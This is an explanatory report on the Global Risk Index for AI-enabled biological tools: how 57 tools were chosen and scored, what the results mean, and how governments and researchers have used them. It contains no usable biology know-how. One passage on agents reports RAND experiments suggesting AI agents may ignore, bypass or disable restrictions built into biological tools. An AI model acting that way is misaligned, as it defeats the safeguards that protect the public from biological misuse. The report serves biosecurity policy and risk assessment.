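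The laboratory will first work on detecting threats early and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Both use AI for defence, whereas CLTR's 2024 recommendations were about limiting the misuse of BTs. The laboratory could later work on misuse too, since the Cabinet Office also gives it a broader mission to understand and prevent biological threats. Basecamp Research, a British company, will give the laboratory access to biological AI models. The laboratory's staff should therefore have the expertise to assess BTs or develop safeguards for them, but the government hasn't said that they will.

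CLTR isn't among the partners in the announcement. By then it had already carried out a broad assessment of BTs itself, with RAND Europe.

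## The Global Risk Index of biological tools

In 2024 CLTR asked AISI to review the whole range of biological tools. In September 2025 CLTR and RAND Europe published their own review, the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. Toby Webster was the first of its six authors, who included Richard Moulange and Cassidy Nelson, both of whom had worked on the 2024 recommendations.

Zakaria (2026), one of the RAND authors, says in the talk *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the project aimed to survey the most advanced tools and develop a repeatable way to assess them. The results would then help governments decide which tools to study in more depth, for example by running them.

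### From 1,131 tools to 57

The team first sorted biological tools into eight categories. Four cover tools that design or alter proteins, small biological molecules, genomes, or viral vectors (viruses that researchers modify to carry genes into cells, as in gene therapy). Another three cover the properties of pathogens, how pathogens interact with their hosts, and how the immune system responds, a category that includes vaccine design. The last covers tools that plan, simulate or automate experiments.

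All of this has ordinary medical uses. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that during the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used AI models of proteins to predict how well new variants would spread and escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Someone trying to make a virus more dangerous might want the same predictions. You therefore can't tell much about a tool's risk from its category, so the team had to look at tools one by one.

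Chan and colleagues found 890 tools by searching the literature, 196 by asking experts and 45 through targeted searches. These add up to 1,131, but they give the total as 1,107, a difference of about 2% that doesn't affect the results below. A bigger concern is that almost four-fifths of the tools came from the literature, so the search could easily have missed private company tools that nobody had written about. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes companies that give outsiders no access to their latest models. Withholding access may prevent some misuse, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to know what the models can do.

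The team then shortlisted 367 tools that might have frontier capabilities and chose 57 of them to score. Zakaria calls the 57 a "minimal set". The team picked them to cover a variety of tasks, technical designs and capabilities relevant to misuse, so they are neither a random sample nor simply the 57 most worrying tools.

### How the scoring works

The score combines a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, roughly what it could contribute to causing harm, with its maturity and availability. The team also mapped tools onto the risk chain to see which steps towards a weapon they might affect.

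Zakaria lists the factors and the resulting ratings but not how much each factor counts, which can change how the tools rank. Suppose, with invented scores from 0 to 1, that one tool gets 0.9 for capability, 0.2 for maturity and 1.0 for availability, while another gets 0.6 for all three. The first tool ranks higher if the scores are averaged (0.70 against 0.60), but the second ranks higher if they are multiplied (about 0.22 against 0.18). The first tool's immaturity sharply lowers its score under multiplication, whereas its easy availability makes up for that in an average.

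The index sorts the tools into three groups:

| Rating | What the team advises | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Action recommended | 13 | 22.8% |
| Amber | Consider action, case by case | 15 | 26.3% |
| Neither | No immediate action | 29 | 50.9% |

Several of the Red tools can, for example, predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Vaccine researchers wanted something very similar from AI during Covid-19. A Red rating is therefore not enough to determine whether the world would be better off without a tool. The team recommends adding cost-benefit analysis to future assessments, which would help answer that question.

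*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that protein engineering had the most tools in need of immediate action. But this is a count, and a category with more finalists has more chances to include a Red tool. Manlangit and colleagues also list five categories where the index has eight, so their description of the index may not be exact.

### Reading the results

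The 23% high-risk share applies only to the finalists. The team chose them from tools that looked advanced, and advanced tools are more likely to have worrying capabilities. If none of the other 1,074 tools would have scored Red, the share among all BTs would be only about 1%.

But many more than 13 tools may deserve a Red rating. The team wanted variety, so it had reason to leave out tools that closely resembled ones already on the list, and the 310 shortlisted tools it didn't score could include near-copies of the Red ones. A government deciding what to do would probably learn more from the kinds of tool that scored Red than from their number or percentage.

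Of the 13 Red tools, 8 (61.5%) are fully open source. Reclassifying one tool would move that figure by almost 8 percentage points. Availability counts towards the score, so open tools are more likely to be rated Red. Chan and colleagues report that 47 of the 57 finalists (82.5%) had at least one open-source component. A tool can have one open component without being fully open, so comparing the two percentages doesn't show that developers are more careful with dangerous tools.

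A better test is whether tools with more misuse-relevant capabilities are harder to get. Chan and colleagues say the index showed no correlation between these capabilities and accessibility. You'd expect one if developers were routinely restricting their riskier tools, so this is some evidence that they weren't. The evidence isn't very strong, because if the calculation covered the 57 finalists, a correlation weaker than about 0.26 wouldn't have been statistically significant by the usual threshold.

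The full list of tools came from 76 countries and the final selection from 24. The United States was the largest contributor and the UK the third largest, according to Manlangit and colleagues. A British law could therefore reach some important developers but would not cover most of the field, which helps explain why the team also recommends international coordination.

### Can documents show what a tool can do?

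The index has the same limits as any assessment based on documents and expert judgement. Its maturity scores partly account for the uneven performance that Peppin and colleagues found in biological tools, but a tool that is mature for its intended use can still be unreliable for an attacker's task.

Chan and colleagues also distinguish between predicting a protein's function, designing a protein that works, generating a whole genome and making a living organism with hazardous properties. They knew of no published study that had used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and shown in experiments that it worked. A tool can deserve its Red rating for helping with one difficult step, even though the remaining steps are still hard.

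Outsiders can't easily check the ratings, because the public version of the index doesn't name the finalists. Manlangit and colleagues think the names were left out deliberately, to avoid helping people who want to cause harm, and they don't name the tools either. This is a sensible precaution, since a public list of the 13 Red tools would save such people some work, and most of those tools are free to download. But without the names, developers can't publicly dispute a rating, and other researchers can't see whether they would have reached the same one.

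As a middle way, a second group of experts could score the same tools in private, without seeing the first ratings, and publish only how often the two groups agreed. If they often disagreed about which tools were Red, governments would know to put less weight on the ratings.

### An ageing list

Most of the finalists had come out in the 18 months before the team did its research. Developers had released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years, so the yearly rate had nearly doubled. By December 2026 the index was more than a year old. If developers have kept releasing tools at a similar pace, a new set of finalists would include many that the team has never scored.

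Zakaria gives two examples of recent jumps in capability. In one, researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made the viruses in a laboratory and found that some worked. Chan and colleagues put the number at 16. They also cite a later analysis which found that the working designs stayed fairly close to known sequences, so the achievement was narrower than it may sound.

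In the other example, Microsoft researchers found that AI-redesigned proteins could get past the software that DNA companies use to screen orders. A paper on the problem showed that updated software could detect such designs, according to Tessa and Anemone (2025), in *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025*. So the risk from a BT can rise or fall without any change to the tool. A design tool that could defeat screening last year may be less worrying now, at least where companies have installed the update.

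### When an agent uses the tools

The index scores tools individually, but AI agents can use several of them together. Zakaria acknowledges that fixed categories can miss risks that arise when capabilities combine, and that connecting BTs to general-purpose AI could make misuse easier. The Frontier Model Forum also warned in July 2026 that agents and BTs together may have capabilities that evaluating either alone would not reveal.

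Agents could affect everything that goes into a tool's score. They might increase capability, for example, by passing one tool's output to the next, so that two tools with modest ratings do something neither could do alone. Nobody could assess all these combinations by hand, since 57 tools make 1,596 possible pairs, before counting groups of three or more.

Agents could also make a tool easier to use than its maturity suggests. Academic software often has awkward inputs and poor instructions, which have probably kept some people from using it. An agent can prepare the inputs, write the missing code and explain the results. But Lee and colleagues found that agents are inconsistent, which may limit how much they help novices.

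As for availability, the Frontier Model Forum warns that agents might help people rebuild a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software. Agents might also help restore abilities that a developer deliberately left out. Chan and colleagues describe researchers who did this without depending on an agent. A model's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, and the researchers partly undid the exclusion with further training. The restored ability was modest, but the case suggests that leaving out data isn't enough by itself.

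This is also a problem for technical safeguards, which CLTR recommended in 2024 and the Global Risk Index recommends again. The Forum cites RAND experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable restrictions inside a biological tool. It therefore also wants safeguards in the general-purpose model and the surrounding software, with logs, extra authorisation and human review for riskier work.

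Agents do give defenders one advantage. A university group that publishes a BT can't see who uses it, but a company that runs an agent on its own computers can see which tools the agent uses. The company could watch for requests involving Red tools if someone had privately told it which tools those were. This wouldn't work for agents built on models whose weights are public.

Future versions of the index could score each tool twice, once for a person working alone and once for the same person with a current AI agent. The largest gaps would show where agents matter most. The second score would need updating often because agents are improving quickly.

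### How people outside the UK have used the index

Within weeks of the index's publication, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an October update to a global scientific assessment, reproduced its chart of the growing number of biological tools. The report uses the chart to support a point about specialised knowledge becoming more widespread. The chart is decent evidence that more tools exist, but one very good tool could matter more than many weak ones.

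The full *International AI Safety Report 2026* followed in February. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, led the work, and about 100 experts contributed. It reports that 23% of the "highest-performing tools" had high misuse potential and that 61.5% of these were fully open source. The report keeps the qualification that the 23% figure applies only to advanced tools.

The next sentence of that report describes a different study, which found that only 3% of 375 biological tools, or about 11, had any safeguards. Those 375 tools are a different set from the index's 57 finalists, so you can't work out how many Red tools have safeguards without knowing how the two lists overlap.

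*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, repeats the 23% figure less precisely. It lists the figure under what had changed in a year and says that these tools "now" have high misuse potential. The index is a single snapshot, so it can't show whether the share has risen. The share could even fall while the danger grows, if developers released many harmless advanced tools alongside a few very risky ones.

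At a hackathon in April 2026, Manlangit and colleagues tried to build on the index by checking whether American and British rules covered protein engineering tools. They didn't have the names of the finalists, so they started with a public dataset of 361 protein models and linked 42 to American institutions and 11 to British ones. The dataset left out some influential models, so it was only a rough substitute for the index's own list.

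They then examined 14 American policies and 4 British ones. None created an enforceable duty at the point where an AI model produces a protein design. The rules mostly apply later, when someone orders genetic material or begins certain kinds of research. The British policies they examined don't include the 2024 guidance on synthesis screening, but adding it wouldn't change the finding, because the guidance is voluntary and also applies later.

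This gap may not be a mistake. Researchers produce huge numbers of protein designs, nearly all of them harmless, and having to report each one would be a heavy burden. Checking designs when someone tries to make them may be more practical. The argument for earlier controls is stronger if screening can't keep up with new designs, or if people can avoid it by making DNA themselves.

Most of this attention is citation and discussion, and none of these examples shows a government changing a rule because of the index. The Frontier Model Forum also uses the index as a source on how to define BTs and assess their risk. This use may matter more, since the Forum's members build the agents that could operate these tools.

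Nelson also signed the 2025 statement by NTI's AIxBio Global Forum, which had more than 40 signatories, including Bengio, the geneticist George Church, the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and several Chinese scientists. They thought that without sufficient guardrails, a malicious actor might be able to use AI to design pathogens worse than those in nature "within the next few years", though they called the timeline uncertain. They signed as individuals, so this isn't an official CLTR forecast, but the range of signatories shows that concern about BTs extends well beyond CLTR.

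### Updating the scores and testing the tools

RAND is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which it plans to update continuously. RAND describes existing assessments as "mostly static and descriptive". The observatory would eventually search the web for new biological tools automatically. A language model would first screen the tools using their technical descriptions, and experts would then review those that seemed most important. The public would see summaries, while trusted governments would get the detailed assessments.

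Automation should help with the large number of new tools, but a language model that reads a developer's description can't find a capability the developer never mentioned. If the model wrongly gives a tool low priority, an expert may never look at it. RAND could check for this by having experts review a random sample of the low-priority tools.

RAND also plans a calculator for developers that would estimate a model's risk from its characteristics and their release plans, and suggest voluntary safeguards. Developers could use it before publishing a model's weights, so it might prevent a problem that a Red rating would only identify after release. Careless or hostile developers could enter answers that understate the risk, or not use the calculator at all. RAND says it won't serve as a safety certificate, which should make a good result less useful for publicity.

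The Global Risk Index also calls for urgent evaluation and red-teaming of the priority tools, which is the next step in the sequence that Smith and colleagues proposed in 2024. Someone still has to decide, for each Red tool, whether a test would add enough to justify its risks.

The usefulness of a test also depends on how the developer released the tool. For the eight Red tools that are fully open source, a bad result would come too late to limit access, but it could still help screening companies prepare for new designs or lead a funder to attach conditions to the next version. The developers of the other five may still control something important, such as the model's weights, and could decide to keep it private.
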